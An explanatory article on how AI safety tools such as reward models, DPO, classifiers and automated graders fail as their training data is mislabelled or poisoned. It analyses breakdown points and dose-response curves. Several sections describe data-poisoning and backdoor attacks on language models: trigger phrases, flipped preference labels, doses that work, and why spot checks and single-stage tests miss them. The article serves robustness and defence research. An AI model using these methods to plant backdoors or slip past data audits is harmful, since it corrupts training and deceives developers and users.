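# Gradual and abrupt failure of AI safety tools as their data is contaminated

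## Contaminated data, breakdown points and the shapes of failure

AI safety tools are methods that developers use to shape, restrict or measure the behaviour of an AI model, usually a language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers build nearly all of these tools from data that people supply by comparing answers, labelling conversations as harmful or harmless, writing test questions or collecting examples of good conduct. Some of that data is always wrong, because annotators tire and disagree, software bugs swap labels, and outsiders may plant false examples. Statisticians have studied since the 1960s how far an estimate can move when part of its data is bad, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

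### The tools and their data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person marks the better answer in each pair, and the developer fits a reward model to those choices. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model as a language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, the score. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the same pairs to train the main model directly, making the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

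Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It needs no comparisons, because the example answers show the behaviour the developer wants. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, a grader can replace human judgement. It marks each attempt right or wrong, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Graders rely on reference answers, unit tests (short programs that check whether code works correctly) or labelled examples.

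Two other tools work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. To make a steering vector, a researcher records activations on examples that show some trait and on examples that lack it, then subtracts the average of the second group from the average of the first. Adding this vector to the model's activations as it runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. A probe is a small classifier, trained on labeled activations, that predicts a property such as whether a statement is false.

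Constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Their training examples come largely from another model, which writes them to fit a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Data filters score documents before training and discard those above a cut-off, which developers often set at a percentile of the scores. The 99th percentile breaks down at a far smaller share of bad data than the median does. Evaluations test the finished model on a fixed set of questions, and leaks of those questions contaminate the results. Public leaderboards rank models by the votes of people who compare their answers, and fake votes contaminate the rankings.

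### The breakdown point

The contamination fraction ε is the share of a dataset that is wrong, mislabelled or planted. If 500 of 10,000 comparisons are mislabelled, ε is 5%. In the standard model, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, the data follow a mixture (1 − ε)F₀ + εH, where F₀ is the distribution of the good data and H can be any distribution (Loh, 2023, *Robust statistics*).

Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the breakdown point. Hampel had a method for approximating the effect of a little contamination with a straight line and, as Hampel (2005) recalls in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, wanted some indication of how much contamination the approximation could handle and still be useful. The simplest candidate was the amount at which the estimate goes to infinity. The easiest version to use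 is the one for finite samples that David Donoho and Peter Huber worked with in 1983. If k is the smallest number of the n data points that can be altered to push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value, the breakdown point is k/n.

A sample of eleven numbers from *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) illustrates the idea. In order of size, the numbers are 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 five times, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9. Their mean is about 1.42 and their median, the sixth value, is 1.3. If somebody changes the 1.9 to 1,900, the mean jumps to about 174 while the median stays at 1.3. A larger false entry would push the mean further, without limit.

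Five false values cannot move the median arbitrarily far either. At worst, an adversary can raise it to 1.9 by overwriting the five smallest numbers with enormous ones, or lower it to 1.0 by overwriting the five largest with huge negative ones, so it stays within the range of the honest data. With a sixth false value, the middle value can itself be false, and the median can be anything. Its breakdown point in this sample is therefore 6/11, and in large samples it approaches 1/2. A single false value can move the mean arbitrarily far, however large the sample, so the mean's breakdown point approaches 0 as the sample grows.

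The median absolute deviation, a common measure of spread, is the median of the numbers' distances from their own median. For the same eleven numbers, it is 0.2. Davies and Gather point out that changing the 1.0 to 1.3 reduces it to exactly zero, because six of the eleven numbers are then identical. By convention, a measure of spread also breaks down when it falls to zero, so one ordinary-looking value is enough to break it here. In a sample of eleven without ties, the same measure would withstand four bad values. A breakdown point can therefore depend on the data as well as the formula.

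The definition assumes the worst possible bad values and, for an average, values of unlimited size. AI safety data often has a limited range, such as preference labels that can only be A or B and grader verdicts that can only be right or wrong. If the eleven numbers were yes-or-no votes, one false vote could move their mean by at most 1/11. An estimate with a breakdown point of 0 can therefore decline gradually in practice. A tool can also become useless while its error is still finite. For example, a safety classifier at chance level has failed, though its error rate is only 50%. For most of these tools, then, the breakdown point is a guide to the worst case, and how they fail in practice has to be measured.

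### Random and targeted errors, shares and numbers

Random contamination, such as labels flipped by chance, follows no plan, while targeted contamination is bad data chosen to produce a particular failure. The same amount of each can have very different effects. Suppose 60% of a large electorate prefers model A to model B. If chance flips 20% of all votes, A's share falls to 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and A still wins. If an attacker instead changes the same number of votes from A to B, A's share falls to 40%. The attacker could reverse the result by changing just over 10% of the votes, whereas random flips would, on average, have to affect more than half.

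Errors can also follow a pattern without an attacker. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the labels on 30% of the comparisons used to train reward models. Swapping the pairs whose two answers differed most in score left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Human annotators are also most likely to mislabel those close pairs, so an experiment with random swaps may understate the harm from ordinary human error.

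Contamination can be measured as the share of bad data or the number of bad examples. Only the share matters for an average, but the success of a backdoor can depend more on the number. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a certain cue, the trigger, is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. This more than twentyfold difference in share had little effect on the outcome.

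The share of poisoned examples can matter as well as their number. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) kept the number fixed and varied the share. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on them alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the instruction, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to under 5%. Fine-tuning on this mixture produced a backdoor, and the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

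### Four shapes of dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots a tool's performance against the amount of bad data. In the simplest case, the damage is proportional to the amount of bad data. The average of yes-or-no votes behaves this way when the false votes are all yes or all no.

Damage can also accelerate, so that each further percentage point of contamination does more damage than the one before. The median behaves this way when the good data follow a bell curve and every bad value lies far above it. Contamination of 10% shifts the median by 0.14 standard deviations, 20% by 0.32, 40% by 0.97 and 49% by 2.06. The curve steepens all the way to the breakdown point at 50% without a jump, so a breakdown point is not the same as a threshold. Hampel's rule of thumb is that a straight line extrapolated from small amounts of contamination is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown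 point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, the line gives a shift of 0.16 at 12.5% contamination, a quarter of the breakdown point, where the true shift is 0.18. At 40% it gives 0.50, about half of the true shift.

There is a general reason to expect the damage to a trained model to accelerate as contamination increases. Training moves a model's parameters towards the values where error is lowest. A small amount ε of bad data shifts those values by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error rises with the square of the distance. The added error on clean data should therefore grow as ε², so that doubling the bad data quadruples the damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, proved a version of this argument but also found that real language models depart from it. They mixed gibberish or French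 text into the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, but a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. On their account, which relies on some untested assumptions about training, larger models start near a = 1, where damage is proportional to ε, and move towards a value between 1 and 2.

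A threshold is an amount of bad data around which performance changes much faster than elsewhere. In *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), the rate of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, jumped at around 250 poisoned examples and then levelled off. (Souly and colleagues also found a figure of 250 documents, but this looks like a coincidence, since the training methods and behaviours differ.) The sharpest case involves useful data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many of the facts a model of 410 million parameters could recall. Recall stayed near zero when the biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, and reached 80% when they made up 40%. A model also has to memorise a planted falsehood, so the result plausibly applies to bad data, but only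 by analogy.

The last shape rises and then falls as the poisoned share of the data grows. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, Clarke and colleagues found no German answers when none of the lists were poisoned, a peak of 58.7% when 30% were, and none again when all were. They attribute the fall to the loss of clean lists without the name Michael, which let the model separate the name from the task of continuing a list. The height and position of the peak varied between repeated experiments. The fall is not guaranteed, because one other model learned to give German answers from poisoned data alone once it had 100,000 examples.

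Distinguishing gradual from abrupt failure takes more contamination levels than many experiments include. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for instance, compares reward-model training and DPO with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. Three levels are enough to rank methods, but a smooth decline and a sudden drop at 30% could both fit the same three results.

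### Dose and training time

Behaviour can change suddenly as the dose of bad data increases or as training proceeds. Researchers study the effect of dose by training many models, each with a different amount of bad data, and comparing the results at the end. They study change over training by following one model on one dataset, and may see a behaviour appear abruptly partway through. An abrupt change during training does not imply an abrupt change with dose, because every model might acquire the bad behaviour suddenly, at a different point in training, while the final level still rises smoothly with dose.

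The effects of dose and training time are easy to confuse, because when bad examples are scattered evenly through a dataset, a model halfway through training has seen about half of them. A threshold in dose may appear only because training stopped too early for the low doses to take effect.

Gu and colleagues tested that possibility by training for longer. With biographies making up 20% of the data, they trained a 70-million-parameter model for sixteen times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Recall remained near zero. As they lowered the share of biographies, the training needed to reach a given level of recall grew at first in proportion to 1/share, then exponentially or faster. This is the kind of evidence that justifies the term phase transition, which implies a threshold where the long-run outcome changes in kind and not only in degree.

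### How much data to check

Checking data costs money, and how much damage it prevents depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a review would cut the share of bad examples in a dataset from 4% to 2%. If damage is proportional to that share, the review halves the damage. If damage grows with the square of the share, the review removes three quarters of it. With a threshold at 3%, the review removes nearly all of the damage, and with a threshold at 1%, it removes almost none. On a rise-and-fall curve, a partial clean-up can increase the damage. In the German experiment, replacing 70% of an entirely poisoned dataset with clean lists brought the backdoor to its peak.

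Whether contamination is measured as a share of the data or as a number of examples matters just as much. Spot checks that work well against sloppy labelling are close to useless against a planted backdoor, because the number of examples a reviewer must check depends on the share that are bad. If that share is ε, a reviewer who draws examples at random needs about 3/ε of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. That is 300 examples when 1% are bad and 3,000 when 0.1% are. Souly and colleagues hid 250 documents in their largest training set. If those documents' share of the text is also their share of the documents, the reviewer would need to check nearly two million documents.

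Testing the tool instead of the data can also miss contamination. Wu found that flipping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alarm most auditors, although the model's scores had already changed measurably. In the German experiment, an auditor who trained a model on only the suspicious lists would have seen no German.

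## Preference training with wrong or planted human judgements

Random mistakes in preference labels make the better answer look less far ahead than it is. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and chance then flips a share ε of the recorded labels. A record can favour A in two ways: the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. The recorded share for A is therefore

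q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which rearranges to q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

A's lead over an even split shrinks to (1 − 2ε) of its true size. (For a judge who errs equally often in both directions, this factor equals Youden's index, a measure of how well a grader separates right from wrong.) For an answer that people truly prefer 80% of the time, the formula gives these values:

| Labels flipped (ε) | Apparent preference for A | Signal left (1 − 2ε) | Comparisons needed |
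|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.0 | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 0.8 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 68% | 0.6 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 62% | 0.4 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 56% | 0.2 | 25× |
| 45% | 53% | 0.1 | 100× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column follows from sampling error. With n comparisons of two closely matched answers, the recorded share is typically off by about 1/(2√n). If the lead shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2ε), keeping A as clearly ahead as before means shrinking the sampling error by the same factor, which takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. Pairs in which one answer is strongly preferred need somewhat more, because flips also make the individual votes more variable. With 30% of votes flipped, an 80% preference needs about nine times as many comparisons.

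With unlimited data, A stays ahead at any flip rate below 50% and falls behind at any rate above it, so there is a phase transition at 50%. A dataset of fixed size can become too small before that point, because the data requirement grows increasingly fast as the flip rate rises. Raising the flip rate from 0% to 10% multiplies the requirement by 1.6, from 20% to 30% by 2.3, and from 30% to 40% by 4.

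Flips also compress a reward model's scores. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one answer is preferred, so an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39. Flipping 30% of the labels reduces the apparent preference to 62% and the gap to 0.49. Large gaps shrink most, because the apparent preference can't exceed 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. At 10% flips, no gap can exceed 2.2, however much better one answer is. These flips don't change which answer scores higher, which helps to explain why Wu's reward model lost so little accuracy at 10% flips although its scores had changed.

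### How much noise trained models tolerate

The most detailed curve for random errors comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The researchers used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise posts and hold conversations. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, so the researchers knew exactly how many labels were wrong. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's.

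Below 30% noise, making another ten percentage points of the labels wrong lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong, so training on very bad data still helped overall. With purely random labels, it fell below 50%. Most of the damage occurred as noise approached 50%, which is the acceleration that the data requirement predicts. Stronger regularisation, which holds a model closer to its starting point or makes it harder to memorise individual examples, did not help.

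Gao and colleagues also compared uniform flips with noise that falls mostly on close pairs, and found no significant difference at equal noise rates. Wu, by contrast, nearly destroyed a reward signal by swapping the closest 30% of pairs. The results probably differ because Wu swapped every one of those pairs, which reversed the signal among them. In Gao's 2024 experiment, the chance of a wrong label never exceeded 50%, even for close pairs, so the signal among them weakened but did not reverse.

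A newer experiment also found that damage grew faster as more preferences were flipped, though over a narrower range. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons with some of the preferences flipped. They compared it with the same model trained without added flips, so a win rate of 50% means no damage. The win rate fell to 45.9% at 10% flips, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. The first two steps each lowered it by about four points and the third by seven. With three runs per level and standard deviations of up to 1.8 points, this is reasonable evidence of acceleration, but four levels are too few to show where the curve becomes steep.

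Experimenters add flipped labels to data that already contains errors. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 19–37% of crowd workers' judgements on one benchmark were wrong, and they put the usual range in preference data at 20–40%. If signal is defined as 1 minus twice the error rate, the signal left after two independent sources of error is the product of what each would leave alone. If 20% of the labels were already wrong and an experimenter flips 30% at random, the remaining signal is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so 38% of the labels are now wrong. A developer whose data is already 30% wrong is therefore close to the steep part of the curve, although randomly flipping a further 10% would raise the total only to 34%.

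### Correcting for flipped labels

Several variants of DPO are meant to undo the shrinkage. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as false with probability ε, so training stops widening the gap between two answers once the model's implied preference reaches 1 − ε. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels from the loss and divides the result by (1 − 2ε), so that its training loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels.

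*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods by how strongly each one updates the model on a given pair. In ordinary DPO, the strength of the update is 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the probability the model currently gives the recorded preference. cDPO subtracts the flip rate, ε, from that strength. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at 10% flips and 0.75 at 30%. The larger update offsets the shrinkage caused by flips on average, but it also magnifies chance fluctuations, so rDPO still needs more data.

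Luo and colleagues tested both methods, giving each the true flip rate, along with two methods that judge each comparison separately. PLC-DPO estimates whether a pair is clean, flipped or tied and mixes the corresponding training losses. Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1 and lowers it when the partly trained model strongly contradicts the label. All win rates in the table are against ordinary DPO without added flips:

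| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two rows are flat up to 30%, so the choice of training method can remove the decline over that range. The reason is less clear. RW-DPO lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the clean ones. PLC-DPO did just as well, although it was no better than chance at directing its correction to flipped pairs rather than clean ones. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO without added flips, so they may have been correcting errors in the original labels, or they may simply improve training.

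No method can find the flips perfectly. If the true score gap between two answers is d, and flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible test misjudges a single label with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 2. Flips are therefore hardest to detect on close pairs, where human mistakes are most common.

Each correction also rests on an assumption about the errors. rDPO requires a known flip rate and assumes that it is the same for every pair. Xu and colleagues let the rate vary with the length of the answers, how predictable their text is and how far apart the model places them, but their guarantee holds only if those features predict the errors. RW-DPO needs a first round of training that moves the model in roughly the right direction.

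Patterned errors can violate that last assumption. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, when label flips depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers, the angular error of the preference learned by ordinary DPO rose from 0.38 to 0.59. RW-DPO did best of the methods tested, but its error was still 0.57, where correct labels would have given 0.15.

### Targeted errors

An attacker can reverse a preference without flipping half the dataset, because the factor (1 − 2ε) also applies to any subset. Suppose 1% of the comparisons contain a particular trigger and an attacker flips all of them. Across the whole dataset, the flip rate ε is 1% and 98% of the signal remains. Among comparisons with the trigger, ε is 100% and the factor is −1, so the preference is fully reversed. A correction such as rDPO, set to a flip rate of 1%, would barely change anything.

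*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests the effects of poisoned preference data. The researchers flipped labels on prompts containing a trigger so that a 7-billion-parameter model would give worse answers when the trigger appeared. On their measure of damage, ordinary DPO scored 30.0 and rDPO 28.6. The best of the five training methods they tried, one less prone to overfitting, scored 22.7.

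Which labels are flipped matters even without a trigger. In *RLHFPoison*, an early demonstration, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. When they picked the flips at random from pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer, the model gave longer answers than an unpoisoned one on 57.1% of prompts. Selecting the flips for their effect raised this to 73.1%. The selected flips also did less damage to safety, so that attack was harder to notice. The share of harmful answers was 7.4% without poisoning, 13.7% with random flips and 9.9% with selected ones.

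*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation for the difference between random and deliberately chosen label flips. It studies DPO for a simplified model whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. Flipping one label changes the training gradient, which determines how training moves the parameters, by a vector that stays the same throughout training. Random flips add up to a push against the whole learned preference, but an attacker can pick flips whose vectors add up to a chosen direction.

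An attacker who flips preference labels to steer DPO towards a chosen policy needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where g is the clean data's gradient at that policy and β is a DPO setting. Policies further from what the clean data supports therefore require more flips, but the number rises without a sudden jump. Because the gradient is a sum over all comparisons, the minimum share of labels the attacker must flip for a given policy stays roughly the same as the dataset grows. By contrast, the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. The formula gives only a minimum, and no set of flips will work if the gradient changes they can produce do not combine into the right direction.

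The amount of poisoned data reported for an attack is not necessarily the least that would work. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* describes a 2025 method that can take a poisoned dataset and find another with fewer flipped preference labels that produces the same reward function.

The same three researchers also propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). It requires an upper limit K on the number of labels an attacker flips, but makes no assumption about which ones. It removes the K comparisons whose reversal would move the gradient most, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. This caps the worst-case damage at a level that rises gradually with K, but the developer loses informative comparisons even when there has been no attack. The guarantees cover the simplified linear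 model, and beyond it the researchers tested only small nonlinear models.

### From the reward model to the policy

In RLHF, bad labels reach the final model, or policy, only through the reward model. The main experiment on how they get there is from 2023. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who adds a trigger word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of a public dataset and trained reward models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Accuracy here is the percentage of test pairs in which the safer answer gets the higher score:

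| Poisoned share | 7B, with trigger | 7B, without trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3 | 73.1 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 74.5 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 42.3 | 74.6 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 74.1 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 74.4 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 27.2 | 74.1 | 28.4 |

If the trigger exactly reversed the 7B model's judgements, its accuracy would fall from 73.3% to 26.7% (100 − 73.3). Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 examples, caused about two thirds of that fall, and poisoning 5% caused almost all of it. The damage, which only a test with the trigger would reveal, therefore rises steeply at first and then levels off. The experiment included no level between 0 and 212 examples, so there could be a threshold below 0.5%. From 0.5% upwards, accuracy changes gradually and the score gaps in favour of harmful answers keep widening.

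It took more poisoned data to backdoor the policy than to corrupt the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for this stage of RLHF. They then used a clean reward model to score its answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. At 4% poisoning the trigger had no visible effect, although the poisoned reward model already ranked most triggered pairs in the wrong order at 0.5%. At 5% the backdoor appeared in both model sizes, and at 10% it was stronger.

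Part of the explanation is that the attacker cannot write the policy's answers. PPO can only reinforce harmful answers that the model itself produces, and it also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. As Xu and colleagues set out, the ideal result of such training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. The odds of a harmful answer therefore become

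odds after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/β),

where Δ is the score advantage of harmful answers over harmless ones. Suppose the model starts with one harmful answer in a thousand. An advantage of 6.9β brings the share to 50%. Half that advantage brings it to only 3%, and one and a half times that advantage brings it to 97%. A steady widening of the score gap can thus produce a threshold in behaviour, even though the underlying curve is smooth.

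The 5% figure depends on the set-up. With a second pass through the prompts, the backdoor appeared at 3%, although it was weaker than after one pass at 5%. It also appeared at 3% when all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, but then it carried over poorly to other harmful topics. Extra training moved the threshold, so there is no sign of a phase transition at 5%. The measurement may also have made the change look sharper than it was. Rando and Tramèr recorded one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, so a harmful answer could have gone from very unlikely to fairly likely without being recorded.

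Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of threshold in *Best-of-Venom*. They tried to make a model mention a company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a favourable or unfavourable tone. They trained it with best-of-N, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the picks become the next round's training data. They ran 24 attacks, with poisoned pairs making up 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another. Eighteen counted as successes because the wanted mentions kept rising and reached at least 10% of answers after three rounds.

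The attacks' success depended on how often the reward model scored a poisoned answer above the one people had originally preferred. Below 82.8%, the attacks failed, except for one at 71.4% that ended with the wanted mention in 11.2% of answers. In ten of the twelve favourable-tone attacks, the model produced the wanted mention on at least 95% of prompts, while five of the unfavourable-tone attacks ended at 3% or less. This split fits a self-reinforcing process, in which the answers selected in each round make similar answers more common in the next.

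Baumgärtner and colleagues drew the 82.8% boundary afterwards through 24 results, rather than finding it by raising the dose step by step, and the attacks differed in more than the reward model's accuracy. They also found that every attack succeeded if the model mentioned the target in the right tone in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning began. (This is a share of answers and is unrelated to the 5% of training data in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.) The starting rate matters because the reward model can pick an answer with a wanted mention only if the model produces one. By simple arithmetic, a set of 32 answers has an 82% chance of containing at least one such answer at a starting rate of 5.3%, but only a 28% chance at 1%.

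Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much the threshold depends on that starting point. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, they poisoned supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) was enough for the trigger to produce harmful answers more than 90% of the time. PPO or DPO on clean data afterwards brought that rate close to zero. Poisoning only the reward model's data had little effect, even at 5%. When they poisoned both stages, the backdoor survived PPO.

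In the odds formula, poisoned fine-tuning data raises the odds of a harmful answer before preference training, and poisoned preferences raise the harmful answer's advantage, Δ. Each therefore reduces how much of the other an attacker needs. If one answer in ten is already harmful, an advantage of 2.2β, instead of 6.9β, is enough to raise that share to 50%.

These results also cast some doubt on the older 5% figure. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also put their poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. They report that the attack works with clean fine-tuning data too, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect at the same poisoning rate. Both findings could be right, since the models, data and triggers differ, but a developer should not treat 5% as a safety margin. Testing each dataset separately would have been falsely reassuring here, because each looked nearly harmless by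 itself.

### Poisoned comparisons in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to weaken the effect of poisoned data, and its best-known dose-response curve has no obvious threshold. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and counted how often models mentioned a planted name, such as Tesla, when the trigger was present. They report that the logarithm of this frequency rises linearly with the poisoned share. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the fitted line is log f = 93.94r − 7.22, where f is the frequency and r is the poisoned share.

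With natural logarithms, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 2.6. The line gives 0.07% with no poison, 0.12% with 0.5% poison, 1.2% with 3% and 8% with 5%. For this model, the equation suggests that small doses have small effects and that most of the damage comes at the top of the range. This conflicts with Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially.

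A straight line on a logarithmic scale can describe only the lower part of such a curve, because it implies exponential growth and a frequency cannot exceed 100%. For Qwen-1.5-14B, a larger model, the fitted line gives an impossible 140% at a dose of 5%. At 3% it gives about 6%, whereas the rise measured in the main experiment was 65 percentage points.

The odds formula may reconcile Fu and colleagues' log-linear curve with the thresholds found under PPO. DPO has the same ideal policy as RLHF, so the formula applies to it too. If the score advantage Δ grows in proportion to the dose, the odds of the planted behaviour grow exponentially. The resulting curve looks log-linear while the behaviour is rare, looks like a threshold as the behaviour approaches half of all answers, and levels off near 100%. This remains an interpretation, because no experiment has yet traced a single model through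 all three parts with closely spaced doses.

Doses that work in one DPO experiment have little effect in another. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, poisoned comparisons alone reached full success at a dose of 2%, and adding a little poisoned fine-tuning data lowered the required dose to 1% or less. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, used a dose of 10% to make models speak negatively about AI whenever the topic came up. The models learned the planted preference on nearly all the training pairs, but on new prompts, negative answers rose from 1% to only 30% in one model and 7% in the other. Their other attacks, which used supervised fine-tuning, succeeded at least 82% of the time at doses of 2–10%.

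The suggested explanation is that DPO rewards a gap between the probabilities of two answers and does not directly reward the chosen one. If the rejected answer becomes a hundred times less likely while the chosen answer's probability stays the same, the model has learned the preference perfectly but is no more likely to give the chosen answer. Checking whether a model has learned the planted preferences can therefore overstate the danger, while tests without the trigger understate it.

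The model and the trigger can matter more than the amount of poisoned data. When Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data, the average increase in mentions of the planted names ranged from under 1 percentage point to 82 across 22 models, and larger models were not consistently safer. For one of those models, Llama-3-8B, changing only the wording of the trigger moved the increase in mentions of Tesla from 5 points to 97.

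## Reinforcement learning with a grader that makes mistakes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic grader. Developers can grade outputs with answer keys, unit tests or another language model acting as a judge. Wrong keys, tests that miss bugs and judges trained on faulty labels produce wrong verdicts.

A false positive is a wrong answer that passes, and a false negative is a correct answer that fails. Youden's index, J, combines the two error rates:

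J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass).

J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin toss, and negative if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones. If both error rates equal ε, J is the factor 1 − 2ε from preference training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two graders on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

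### Group-relative updates

The most common training algorithm for this method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
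4. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and the grader makes no mistakes. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the grader also passes one wrong answer, all three passing answers have an advantage of 1.29, and the update strengthens the wrong answer as much as the two correct ones. If all eight answers get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the grades have no effect.

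### The law of motion

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how grader errors affect this process. Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a particular question, and let z be the log-odds of a bad answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). The average GRPO update changes z at the rate

dz/dt = −η p(1 − p)(A_good − A_bad),

where η is the learning rate and A_good and A_bad are the average advantages of good and bad answers. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so this factor appears a second time in the equation for p.

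The grader's errors affect only the gap between the two advantages. A good answer's average reward is the share of correct answers that pass, and a bad answer's is the share of wrong answers that pass. The difference between them is J, and subtracting the group average from both leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p), makes the gap J/σ(p). The law is therefore

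dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)².

Here σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all answers that pass. As long as the model gives both good and bad answers, everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. Bad answers die out when J is positive and take over when J is negative. When J is 0, p has no systematic trend and drifts only because of random sampling.

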